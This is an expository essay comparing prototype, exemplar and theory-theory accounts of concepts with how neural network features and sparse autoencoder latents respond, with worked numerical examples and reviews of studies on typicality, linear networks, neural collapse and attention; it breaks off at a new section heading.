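# Prototype, exemplar and theory-theory accounts of concepts applied to neural network features

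## Three theories of concepts and what a network feature is

Prototype theory, exemplar theory and theory-theory are rival psychological accounts of what a concept such as *bird* consists of in a person's mind. In prototype theory it is a summary of what birds are typically like, in exemplar theory a store of remembered birds, and in theory-theory causal knowledge about why birds are the way they are. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks now face a related question about features. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in a network's internal space, that responds in varying degrees to some recognisable property of the input.

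Suppose a language model has a feature that responds strongly to text about robins, weakly to text about penguins and not at all to text about bricks. "Bird feature" is the obvious label, but the responses to robins and penguins alone fit four different explanations. Training may have built an average bird into the feature, with penguins further from that average than robins. Or the training data may have contained many robin-like birds and few penguin-like ones, and the response may add up the resemblances to them. The network may also encode something like the knowledge that penguins swim where other birds fly, which lowers the response. Or the label may be wrong, because the feature responds to flight, or to small birds in gardens.

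### From definitions to typicality

The three theories were meant to replace the classical view, which takes a concept to be a definition. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, describe the strict form of this view, in which a concept consists of properties that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient for it. For example, someone is a bachelor only if he is unmarried, adult and male, and having all three properties is enough to make him one. If every concept works like this, every category has a sharp boundary and all its members are equally good examples of it. The classical view also assumes, as Smith and Medin (1981) spell out, that the mind keeps one description for the whole class. Someone with the concept *bird* has a single description that covers all birds, and no separate ones for robins, chickens or a pet canary.

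Ludwig Wittgenstein had already questioned this in philosophy. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he observed that an everyday category like games has no defining conditions and that games share only a family resemblance.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested this doubt experimentally. In a 1973 study, she asked people how well various items fitted their idea of a category, and the ratings predicted how quickly people could verify sentences of the form "A (member) is a (category)". For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, including fruit, furniture and bird. They rated each item on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant a very good example. Her instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which you would rather own. When Rosch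 split the students at random into two halves, the halves' mean ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. If all members were equally good examples, the students should have found the question odd and answered it haphazardly.

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) investigated where such ratings come from. They took twenty items from each of six categories and had 400 students list the items' attributes, with a minute and a half per item. Only four of the categories had an attribute that was true of all twenty items, and each had just one. These attributes were too broad to define their categories. People eat fruit, for example, but they also eat many other things. Most shared attributes belonged to only some members of a category. Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute one point for every item in the category that had it, so an attribute of fifteen vehicles was worth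 fifteen points. They then added up the points for each item's attributes to get its score. This measure of family resemblance correlated with rated typicality at between 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the category.

The same lists suggest why definitions seemed plausible for so long. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars, trucks and buses, which do have a lot in common, will feel sure that all vehicles do.

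Two further results from that paper matter for neural networks. First, typical items belonged less to rival categories. When other students named the categories that each item falls under, the intended category was most clearly dominant for the typical items. Typicality therefore involves distance from other categories as well as closeness to one's own. Second, Rosch and Mervis reported a study in which fifteen people per category judged the similarity of every pair of items. A statistical method used those judgements to make a map with similar items close together, and the typical items and the category name itself were near the middle. A neural network also places items in a space, so it is natural to look for typical items near the middle there too.

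Rosch and Mervis offered family resemblance as a description of how categories are structured, and said they were not proposing a model of the mental process. Their correlations would look the same whether people compare a penguin with a summary of birds or with many individual birds they remember.

### Typicality and graded membership

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Graded membership is the idea that an item can belong to a category to a degree. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but hardly anyone would call it only partly a bird. Rosch's ratings measure typicality, and by themselves they don't refute the classical view that categories have sharp boundaries, because a category with a sharp boundary could still have better and worse members.

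McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested category boundaries. Thirty students decided for 540 pairs of words whether the first named a member of the second, then repeated the task in a separate session. Another 24 students rated typicality. The first group agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends, and many reversed their answers on such items between sessions. According to figures quoted in the essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, they changed their minds on 22% of intermediate items, against under 3% for the best examples and the clear non-members. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members.

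Researchers dispute whether typicality and membership have a common source. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that they come from different mental processes, because robins and penguins are equally birds yet differ in typicality. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replies that this doesn't follow, because two measures can depend on the same quantity but change with it in different ways. In his threshold model, that quantity is similarity to whatever represents the category in the mind. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays at zero when similarity is low, climbs through a border region and then levels off at one. Robins and penguins are both past the border region, so both count fully as birds, but robins are more typical because their similarity is higher. Hampton checked this against McCloskey and Glucksberg's data for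 482 items in 17 categories and found that an S-shaped curve of this kind closely related yes-or-no decisions to typicality ratings. This is decent evidence that a single quantity is enough to explain both, but it cannot show that the mind uses only one. Hampton himself lists exceptions in which people rate typicality by one thing and sort by another.

He also points out that some concepts involve an ideal. The more aggressive and hateful a person is, the more typical a bully they are, with no obvious upper limit. For these concepts, the best example is an extreme one, far from the average member.

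The distinction makes penguins a better test case than bookends. People have no doubt that a penguin is a bird, so if a network has learned what people know, a weak response to penguins is unlikely to reflect doubt about membership. A weak response to bookends could reflect either doubt about membership or low typicality.

### Prototypes, exemplars and theories

According to prototype theory, a concept is a weighted summary representation of a category's characteristic properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* gives the example of a child who sees many trees and gradually forms an averaged summary that includes bark, green leaves, and a certain height and outline. Properties that appear more often get more weight. A new object counts as a tree if it resembles the summary closely enough. Flamingos and penguins are atypical birds because they lack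 most of the properties in the bird summary. Like the classical view, prototype theory uses a single description for the whole category, but it doesn't require necessary and sufficient conditions.

Besides Rosch's papers, the founding experiment of prototype theory is in Posner and Keele's *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). They taught people to classify distorted versions of prototype patterns without showing them the originals. Afterwards, people classified the unseen prototypes more easily than other new patterns from the same categories. This is the result that prototype theory explains best, because learners who average what they see will find the average familiar even if they have never seen it. Posner and Keele could not tell whether people formed the abstraction while learning or only when they first saw the prototype.

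Exemplar theory suggests that people may never form an average. Medin and Schaffer proposed that people judge a new item by the stored instances it brings to mind. The more the item resembles remembered members of one category, relative to those of other categories, the more likely people are to put it in that category. On this account, people classify an unseen prototype accurately because it resembles many stored instances at once, so Posner and Keele's result need not involve a stored summary. Robert Nosofsky developed the idea into a general mathematical model in 1986. His *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* extended the model to typicality, treating it as an item's total similarity to the stored members of its category, so a robin is typical because it resembles many remembered birds.

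Exemplar theory is best at explaining how particular instances influence classification. Medin and Schaffer's model implies that an item very close to one known member and far from a second is easier to classify than an item moderately close to both, even if the two items are equally near the average. Their model also multiplies similarities across properties, whereas most rivals add them. They illustrate this with shop mannequins, which resemble people in many ways but which nobody takes for people. Adding the similarities would give a mannequin a high score, but multiplying them allows a single drastic difference, in this case not being alive, to bring the score close to zero.

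Prototype and exemplar theories both rest on similarity, and theory-theory starts from an objection to that. In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity cannot explain why some categories are coherent and others are not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts sports cars with the class of things that are either electrons or clown wigs. A sports car's engine explains its noise and part of its speed, and its speed and looks explain its price. No such explanations connect electrons to clown wigs. This kind of coherence is what theory-theory explains best. It holds that a concept is constituted by its place in a body of causal and explanatory knowledge, so a list of typical properties leaves out what makes the category coherent. The name comes from an older proposal about how people understand one another's minds, but the version discussed here covers concepts in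 general.

Much of the evidence comes from children. Susan Carey reported in 1985 that the youngest children she studied, at about four, understood eating and breathing mainly as things people do, and explained them by needs, wishes and customs. By about eleven, children's knowledge of bodies had changed considerably. Frank Keil in 1989 and Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff in 1997 developed the view further. Under Gopnik and Meltzoff's demanding conditions, a mental theory must be abstract, coherent and causal, yield predictions and explanations that go beyond its original evidence, and change when counterevidence accumulates. Keil called the question of what distinguishes a theory from other stored information the most important problem for research in this tradition, and anyone looking for theories inside a neural network faces it too.

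### What a network feature is

A neural network converts its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In a language model, the list for one word or part of a word at one layer is called an activation vector. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a set of weights, one for each number, and how far a vector extends in that direction is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight. A neuron's activation is a single number in the list, so a neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

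Interest in directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis. In the version set out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), an activation vector is a sum of many directions, each standing for a concept and multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. The hypothesis also assumes that a network represents far more concepts than its space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Some of them overlap, and an input that extends in one direction also extends a little in its neighbours. This interference is another possible explanation for the penguin's weak response.

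A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes in the larger network's activation vectors and tries to rebuild each of them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature it computes an activation strength f:

f = ReLU(w · (x − c) + b)

Here x is the activation vector, and c is a constant vector that the SAE subtracts from every input. Each feature has its own encoder weights w and its own bias b, which is a fixed number. The dot stands for multiplying and adding as above. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. To reconstruct x, the SAE multiplies each feature's output direction, a second set of weights, by the feature's activation strength, then sums the results and adds c.

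Suppose the weighted sum is 7 for a passage about robins, 2.5 for one about penguins and 1 for one about bricks, and the bias is −2. Adding the bias gives 5, 0.5 and −1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The feature responds strongly to robins, faintly to penguins and not at all to bricks. Some SAEs instead use JumpReLU, which sets everything below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 1, the robin passage stays at 5 and the penguin passage drops to 0. The feature now looks like a robin detector, though the language model hasn't changed. A top-k SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, can also set the penguin passage's value to 0 if enough other features have higher values.

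A zero can therefore result from quite different situations, so Bolik and colleagues look at the value before the cut-off. They read a value near zero as weak alignment between the input and the feature, and a strongly negative value as suppression.

An SAE feature's activation strength also differs in shape from both membership and typicality, which matters for anyone using it to draw conclusions about psychology. In Hampton's model, membership is flat at both ends, while typicality can distinguish items along the whole scale, even among non-members. Activation strength is flat at the bottom and has no upper limit. It can rank birds, but it cannot rank a bat as more birdlike than a brick if both have an activation of zero. SAE training also uses no human ratings. It rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and an activation strength is primarily the amount of one direction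 that the SAE uses to rebuild a vector. If that amount tracks typicality, this is a discovery about the network and its SAE, because the training objective does not include typicality.

Psychologists use "feature" for a property of an item, such as having wings, while neural network researchers use it for a unit that responds to something. Bolik and colleagues reserve "feature" for a concept that the model really uses and call the direction an SAE has learned a "latent". It is simplest to call the psychologist's properties "attributes", as Rosch and Mervis did, and to use "feature" for both neurons and SAE directions.

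### The mapping problem

Psychologists devised these theories for people, who can sort birds, rate how typical each one is, and explain why penguins do not fly, whereas a feature only produces a number. So before asking which theory fits, one has to choose what in the network to compare with a concept. The candidates include one feature, a set of features, and the whole network.

If a single feature represents the concept *bird*, researchers can directly compare its activation strengths for different birds with human ratings. If the concept corresponds to a set of features, some might respond to wings, others to nests or feathers, and none to birds as such. The set could still work as a prototype, because prototype theory describes a prototype as a weighted list of attributes. Researchers can also test the whole network without examining its parts, by studying which birds it confuses, how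 it generalises to new ones and what it infers about them.

These choices can give different answers for the same network. For example, a network built to follow exemplar theory could have one unit for each bird it has stored. Each unit would respond most to its own bird and less to other birds the more they differ from it. A researcher who recorded from only one unit would find a best example surrounded by a smooth gradient, and might well report a prototype even though the network contains none. So even a smoothly graded response in one feature is weak evidence for prototype theory.

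Bolik and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice matters. They put words such as *bird*, *robin* and *penguin* into the sentence "This is a ..." and recorded which SAE features were active on each word. They then measured how far the set for each kind of bird overlapped with the set for *bird*, and compared the resulting ranking with human typicality ratings. The correlation was close to zero in most categories. This counts against the idea that the overlap of active features represents typicality. It doesn't count against the robin-and-penguin feature, because the researchers recorded only whether a feature was active, so a feature with a strength of 5 for robins and 0.5 for penguins would count as present in both.

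Treating a concept as a set of features has a further difficulty. An adjective that fits the noun should add features to the set without removing any, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences of phrases, adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and looked at which features were active on the noun. Some of the original features stopped being active as the adjectives accumulated, and the changes corresponded poorly to human judgements of conceptual change. Anyone testing a theory on the feature set for *shovel* therefore has to specify the phrase and sentence the word appears in.

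For theory-theory, the choice of unit depends partly on which version of the theory one holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two. In the first, concepts are the terms of a theory, like *electron* in physics, and get their identity from their relations to the other terms. A single feature could then count as a concept, but recording its activation strengths would not capture the relations that make it that concept, because those lie in its connections to other features. In the second, each concept is itself a small theory, with explanations as its parts. A single feature is too small to be a concept of that kind, so one would have to test at least a group of features and the connections between them.

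## What the mathematics of each theory predicts for an activation

A feature turns each input into a single number. Prototype and exemplar theory have formulas that do the same, so we can give the feature and the formulas the same items and see where their outputs differ. Theory-theory has no formula of this kind.

### The formulas

Prototype and exemplar models treat items as points in a space and assume that similarity falls off with distance. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky uses an exponential curve that he takes from Roger Shepard's work on how people generalise:

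similarity(x, y) = exp(−c × distance(x, y))

Two identical items have a similarity of 1. The constant c, which is unrelated to the vector c in the SAE formula, sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. With c = 1, similarity drops to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to 0.14 at a distance of 2.

Distance can be straight-line or city-block, which is the sum of the differences on each dimension. With city-block distance, the exponential turns the sum into a product, because exp(−(a + b)) = exp(−a) × exp(−b). The result is Medin and Schaffer's rule of multiplying similarities.

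The prototype model compares an item x with the centroid m, the average position of the category's members:

prototype similarity(x) = exp(−c × distance(x, m))

Nosofsky's generalized context model compares x with every stored instance of category A and adds up the results:

S_A(x) = exp(−c × distance(x, a₁)) + exp(−c × distance(x, a₂)) + …

Instances that a person has met more often count for more. To predict how likely people are to put x in A, the model divides by the total over all categories:

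P(A | x) = S_A(x) / (S_A(x) + S_B(x) + …)

For typicality, Nosofsky uses the sum S_A(x) without the division.

A feature follows a different rule:

f(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

This is the ReLU formula for an SAE feature, with the SAE's constant vector absorbed into the bias b. It also describes an ordinary ReLU neuron. The further an input extends in the direction w, the higher the activation, so no input gives a maximum activation, and the formula contains no distance term.

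### A worked example

Suppose a category has three members in a two-dimensional space, at (2, 0), (2, 2) and (5, 1). The third is an outlier, and the centroid of all three is (3, 1). Let c = 1 and use straight-line distance. The feature has weights w = (3, 1), which point toward the centroid, and a bias of −5.

We can test three probes: the centroid, the odd member, and the point (6, 2), which lies in the same direction as the centroid but twice as far from the origin. The last is a caricature, an item that exaggerates what sets a category apart and so lies beyond its average member.

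| Probe | Prototype similarity | Summed exemplar similarity | Feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid (3, 1) | 1.00 | 0.62 | 5 |
| Odd member (5, 1) | 0.14 | 1.08 | 11 |
| Caricature (6, 2) | 0.04 | 0.27 | 15 |

A different probe scores highest under each rule. The centroid scores highest under the prototype model because its distance from the average is zero. The odd member scores highest under the exemplar model because it is itself a stored instance, and that exact match contributes 1 to its score of 1.08. The caricature scores highest on the feature because it extends furthest along w.

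The exemplar result depends on c, however. With c = 0.25, the summed similarities are 2.01 for the centroid, 1.91 for the odd member and 1.40 for the caricature, which is the same order the prototype model gives. When c is low, similarity falls off slowly and the two models become hard to tell apart, so anyone fitting them to data has to estimate c as well.

Dividing summed similarity by its total over all categories changes the order again. With c back at 1 and a rival category whose single member is at (0, 0), the probability of belonging to the original category is 0.936 for the centroid, 0.994 for the odd member and 0.993 for the caricature. The caricature has the lowest summed similarity of the three, but it has a higher probability than the centroid because it is so far from the rival. Nosofsky's model gives a similar result for an experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth (1977),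 predicting the most confident classifications for the unseen prototypes and the highest summed similarity for the frequently shown items.

The feature's activations also contain a comparison with a rival. Take a probe's squared distance from (0, 0), subtract its squared distance from the centroid, and halve the result. This gives (10 − 0)/2 = 5 for the centroid, (26 − 4)/2 = 11 for the odd member and (40 − 10)/2 = 15 for the caricature, which are exactly the activations in the table. In general, for any two prototypes m and r:

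½ (|x − r|² − |x − m|²) = (m − r) · x + ½ (|r|² − |m|²)

Here |x| means the length of x. The right-hand side has the form w · x + b, so a linear feature can measure how much closer an input is to one prototype than to another. If a feature responds more to a caricature than to an average bird, its activation does not measure closeness to the average bird. But the network may still have learned an average bird, and the feature may measure how much closer an input is to that than to something else.

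The exponential also matters because, if similarity were simply the dot product, a summary of the members and a complete store of them would give identical rankings. The caricature's dot products with the three members are 12, 16 and 32, which add up to 60, and its dot product with the centroid is 20, a third of that. The proportion is the same for every input, since adding up dot products with several vectors is the same as taking one dot product with their sum. So if a feature's weights are the sum of many stored birds, they are also, up to a constant, the average bird, and no recording of the feature's activations could show which description is right.

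### When all inputs have the same length

The caricature's advantage on the feature comes from its length. To see this, write out the squared distance between an input and the weight vector:

|x − w|² = |x|² + |w|² − 2 (w · x)

If all inputs have the same length, an input's distance from w depends only on w · x, because the length of w is fixed. Closer inputs have larger dot products, so the feature ranks inputs as a prototype model would with w as its prototype, except that inputs with an activation of zero are tied.

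Shrinking the odd member and the caricature in the example to the centroid's length, about 3.16, moves the caricature exactly onto the centroid and the odd member to about (3.10, 0.62). The activations become 5 for the centroid, 4.92 for the odd member and 5 for the caricature. The caricature's activation is no longer higher than the centroid's, and the odd member's is now the lowest.

Transformers rescale their activation vectors to a nearly constant length before most layers use them. Many then multiply each dimension by a learned factor, but those factors can count as part of w. For neurons that receive normalised vectors, a dot product therefore differs little from closeness to a prototype. The difference can be larger for SAE features, because researchers often train SAEs on vectors taken before normalisation, when their lengths still vary.

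Even so, equal lengths make w a prototype only in the sense of a best-matching point. Whether that point is near the average bird depends on training.

### What a linear network learns

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives exactly what the weights of a deep linear network learn during training. Each layer of such a network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, with no ReLU or other nonlinearity. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output is a list of predicted attributes. Training adjusts two layers of weights to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

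What the network learns depends on the table of which items have which attributes. Singular value decomposition splits any such table into a sum of patterns, called modes. Each mode has a score v for every item, a weight u for every attribute, and a singular value s, which measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. The lists of scores and weights are the table's singular vectors.

One of the simulations uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one attribute, the animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item has one attribute of its own, such as flying. The strongest mode gives all four items the same score. The second strongest separates the animals, which score 0.5, from the plants, which score −0.5. In this second mode, moving has a weight of 0.58, flying and swimming have 0.29 each, having roots has −0.58, and the attribute shared by all four items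 has zero.

Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality for a distinction as its score v, and the prototype as the list of weights u. Two equations connect them, where o is 1 if item i has attribute m and 0 otherwise, and P is the number of items:

v_i = (1 / (P s)) × Σ_m u_m o_im

u_m = (1 / (P s)) × Σ_i v_i o_im

In the first equation, an item's typicality is its projection on the prototype, which is the dot product of its attributes with the prototype's weights, divided by P s. For the canary, 0.58 for moving plus 0.29 for flying is 0.87, and dividing by a P s of 1.73 gives 0.5. The second equation makes the prototype an average of all the items' attributes, weighted by how typical each item is. Knowing which attributes matter for birds requires knowing which things are birds, and vice versa. The decomposition resolves this old circularity by determining both at once from the whole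 table.

This prototype differs from the one in prototype theory in two ways. First, items on the opposite side of the distinction enter the average with negative scores, so the prototype is a contrast between two groups, and having roots counts against being an animal. Second, typicality is a dot product, with no ideal distance, so the most typical items are the ones at the extremes. With the same weights, a hypothetical flying fish that moves, flies and swims scores 0.67, while the canary, the salmon and the average of the two all score 0.5. The flying fish is a caricature of an animal, and it scores highest for the same reason as the caricature in the worked example.

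After training, the network's hidden layer has an axis for each distinction, and an item's position on that axis is proportional to v. But the theory determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation. Individual neurons usually respond to a mixture of distinctions, and their responses differ between networks trained on the same data. So the theory predicts graded typicality along certain directions in the space but doesn't predict it in single neurons.

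The singular values also determine the order of learning. A deep linear network learns a mode with singular value s in a time of roughly (τ / s) × ln(s / ε), where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples, and ε is the mode's small starting strength. The network learns strong modes first, so it separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, and it acquires each distinction fairly suddenly. Between those two steps, it may predict that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals are like but not how fish differ from birds. Children make similar mistakes, such as believing that worms have bones, and these had seemed hard to explain if children learn by gradually accumulating associations. A linear network has no causal knowledge, so neither sudden reorganisation nor systematic error during training is a sign that a network has a theory.

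### Coherence without explanations

The same mathematics yields a measure of category coherence, whatever makes some groupings of things natural to learn and others arbitrary. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f attributes, in an environment of N_o items and N_f attributes. Each member has each of these attributes with probability p. Everywhere else in the table, attributes turn up with a lower probability q. The category's coherence is:

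C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f), where SNR = (p − q)² / (q (1 − q))

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. Above 1, it learns the category better as C increases.

For example, if p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the ratio is 1. In an environment of 1,000 items and 1,600 attributes, a category of 40 items and 40 attributes has a coherence of 1.26 and passes the threshold. A category of 30 items and 30 attributes has a coherence of only 0.71, and the network treats it as noise. Saxe and colleagues say that even a simple network can easily learn the larger category. That seems overstated, because their formula gives an overlap of only about 0.43 between the learned prototype and the true one, where 1 would be a perfect match. The formula assumes very large environments and categories that don't overlap.

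Still, this explains part of what Murphy and Medin thought similarity could not. Electrons and clown wigs share hardly any attributes, so a category that combines them has almost no coherence. Other parts of their argument hold, because the formula takes the list of attributes as given and assigns the same C whether the attributes go together by accident or for a reason.

A linear network is limited because each attribute adds a fixed amount to an item's score, whatever else is true of the item. Being lifeless therefore cannot cancel out a mannequin's human shape, and being unable to fly counts equally against a penguin and a robin with a broken wing. Saxe and colleagues say their model leaves out, among other things, context-dependent computation, the deduction of causal structure and the binding of items to roles in events. Their exact solutions also require small random starting weights,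 slow learning and nearly uncorrelated inputs. I would treat these solutions as a baseline for real networks because they show how much graded, prototype-like structure can come from co-occurrence alone.

### Neural collapse

Nonlinear networks can also end up comparing inputs with averages. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers on seven data sets with three kinds of architecture. They kept training long after the networks made almost no mistakes on the training images, and examined the last layer before the output.

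Neural collapse is the name for several changes that happened together. The activation vectors of images from the same class moved closer to the class average. The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, approached equal lengths and moved as far apart as possible. The weights that the network used to score each class lined up with that class's average. In the end, the network's decision rule came close to choosing the class with the nearest average.

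The last change follows from the others by the formula for squared distance. An image's activation vector has the same length whichever class it is compared with, so if the class averages also have equal lengths, the nearest average is the one with the largest dot product. In these classifiers, the weights point at the average member, which is the strongest mathematical and empirical support for prototype theory in this literature.

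Neural collapse supports prototype theory's account of classification but does little to support its account of typicality. If the collapse were complete, all training images of birds would have the same activation vector, so the robins and penguins among them would be equally typical. Prototype and exemplar models would also agree perfectly, because the summed similarity to a hundred instances at the centroid is a hundred times the similarity to the centroid. The equal spacing of classes also removes resemblances between them. A class of sparrows ends up as far from a class of finches as from a class of trucks, whereas the linear networks keep similar things close together.

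It is also doubtful how far the result extends to language models. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists several conditions for neural collapse, including that the number of classes exceeds the number of dimensions by at most one and that training continues after the error reaches zero. A language model chooses its next word or word fragment from tens of thousands of options but usually has far fewer dimensions, and it cannot reach zero error because the same passage can continue in many ways. Neural collapse also concerns the last layer, while many of the features researchers study come from earlier layers.

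### Trained networks as stores of examples

Pedro Domingos reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine keeps its training examples and computes each output by comparing the new input with all of them, using a function called the kernel. Nosofsky's exponential is one example of a kernel. If every trained network is such a machine, exemplar theory would seem to be right about all of them.

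The argument goes as follows. In gradient descent, each training example pushes the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error on that example. The push also changes the output for every other input x, by an amount that depends on how far the two inputs rely on the same weights. To measure this, take the gradient of the output at each input, which is a list of how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. The dot product of the two gradients is the kernel K. Adding up all the pushes over the course of training gives:

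output(x) = initial output(x) − (1/N) × Σ_n ∫ L′_n(t) K_t(x, x_n) dt

Here N is the number of training examples, x_n is the nth example, and L′_n(t) is the slope of the loss on that example at time t. With squared error, this slope is proportional to the remaining error.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, examine how much this formula explains about a network. Putting it into the standard form of a kernel machine requires a single coefficient for each training example. These coefficients depend on the new input, which makes them hard to interpret, and some can be negative. They also explain that kernels based on distance are easy to understand because similarity is highest when two inputs are identical, so the closest examples are responsible for the response. A dot product of gradients need not behave like that, since an input can score higher with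 a different input than with itself if the other one has a longer gradient.

Domingos assumed extremely small learning steps, but later work has relaxed this assumption. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for training in finite steps. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the result to standard training methods such as Adam, though their proof requires smooth networks and so excludes ReLU. They describe prediction as retrieval from a memory in which inputs far apart in ordinary distance can count as close.

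The theorem is too general to be much use here. It covers both the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, whose weights encode prototypes, and networks that memorise, so it cannot show whether a particular feature is closer to an average bird or to a collection of birds. The theorem also concerns a network's output. For a neuron inside the network, the same derivation multiplies the neuron's gradient at x by the output's gradient at x_n, so the formula no longer compares the two inputs using gradients of the same function.

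The order in which a network learns things is similarly ambiguous. Jian and Manning (2026) found that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, distinguished two classes of verbs about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within each class. They took this as evidence that it learns abstractions first. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, applied the same criteria to simulated learners that kept a separate record for each verb and could not generalise. When they removed the random noise of individual observations, classes still appeared first in 85% of 5,400 runs. With noise, the order depended on how strongly the learner smoothed its counts. Classes can appear first partly because the criteria count them as learned once distances between them rank above distances within them, however small both are, but require individual verbs to differ by a fixed amount.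 Houghton and Kapatsinski also suggest that the distinction between item-specific and abstract knowledge may be ill-defined when the same weights encode both.

### Attention as a weighted average

Attention resembles an exemplar model more directly. It is the operation by which a transformer moves information between words. For each word, the model computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector k for every word it can draw on. It then averages those words' value vectors, using these weights:

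weight_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of dimensions in each key. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example in which most of the new representation of "it" comes from "cat".

*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes attention as a kernel smoother, a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values, with more weight on similar cases. If the value were 1 for every bird and 0 for everything else, the weighted average would be Nosofsky's formula for the probability of calling something a bird, with exp(q · k / √d) as the measure of similarity.

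If all keys are equally long, attention weights are the same as those from a bell-shaped function of the distance between query and key, because the query's length cancels out when the weights are normalized. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that attention can compute such a distance-based average exactly, given a suitable transformation of the inputs. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts classical smoothing, which uses geometric distance, with trained attention, which learns its similarity measure from the outcomes it has to predict. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) shows that this measure need not be symmetric, so "penguin" could give "bird" a large weight while "bird" gives "penguin" almost none.

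A more basic difference is that this average covers words in the current text, not stored examples of birds from training. Exemplar theory therefore plausibly describes how a model might use labelled examples in its prompt, but this does little to explain what a bird feature has stored.

### Both theories as density estimation

F. Gregory Ashby and Leola Alfonso-Reese offer an explanation in *Categorization as probability density estimation* (1995) for why the mathematics supports both theories so readily. Each category has a probability density, which is high in regions of the space where its members are common. A classifier with the true densities could calculate which category a new item most probably belongs to. People don't know these densities, so they have to estimate them from examples and feedback.

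The prototype and exemplar models both estimate how a category's members are distributed. The prototype model makes the strong assumption that they form a single hump of a known shape, and estimates only its centre. The exemplar model puts a small hump on every example and adds them up, which statisticians call kernel density estimation. Lowering the constant c widens these humps, which is why it made the exemplar model behave like the prototype model in the worked example. The prototype model should need fewer examples to estimate the distribution accurately if the members form one round cluster, but it will be wrong however many examples there are if they are scattered or fall into several groups.

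Watermelons vary in size much more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between their average sizes is more likely to be a watermelon. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) cites this as a weakness of simple prototype models, although estimating each category's spread as well as its average can fix it. The paper concludes that, technically, prototype and exemplar theories differ only in how many points represent a category. A model could therefore also use a handful of points, such as one each for songbirds, seabirds and penguins.

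Density estimation also gives a reason why a feature might respond most strongly to caricatures. Suppose two categories have bell-shaped densities of equal width. The logarithm of the ratio between the densities is then a linear function of x, proportional to the difference in squared distances in the worked example. A feature that computes this logarithm measures the evidence for one category over the other. That evidence keeps growing as x moves past the category's average member and away from the rival category, because the rival becomes less and less likely. On this reading, activation strength would be a poor measure of typicality even in a network that had learned good prototypes.

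### Why theory-theory has no such formula

Prototype and exemplar models need only the positions of the items and a constant or two. A formula for theory-theory would need a list of variables, the causal links between them, and a rule for what happens when one changes. The theory doesn't supply these for any category. Psychologists have written formulas for particular causal models, but each works only after someone has specified the causal links. Saxe and colleagues add that theory-theory has not included a proposal for how a neural network could infer abstract concepts from a stream of examples.

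Theory-theory makes one prediction about activations: if a feature reflects causal knowledge, the effect of not flying on its activation should depend on why the bird cannot fly. A penguin cannot fly because its wings suit swimming, while a robin with a broken wing cannot fly because it is injured. A feature that adds fixed contributions from each attribute cannot behave this way. An exemplar model can to some extent, because it multiplies similarities, so if it has stored some injured robins, it will treat a new one much like them. To distinguish theory-theory from an exemplar model, a researcher would have to test cases that resemble no stored example and where only causal knowledge gives the right answer.

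## Observing single features from weak to strong activation

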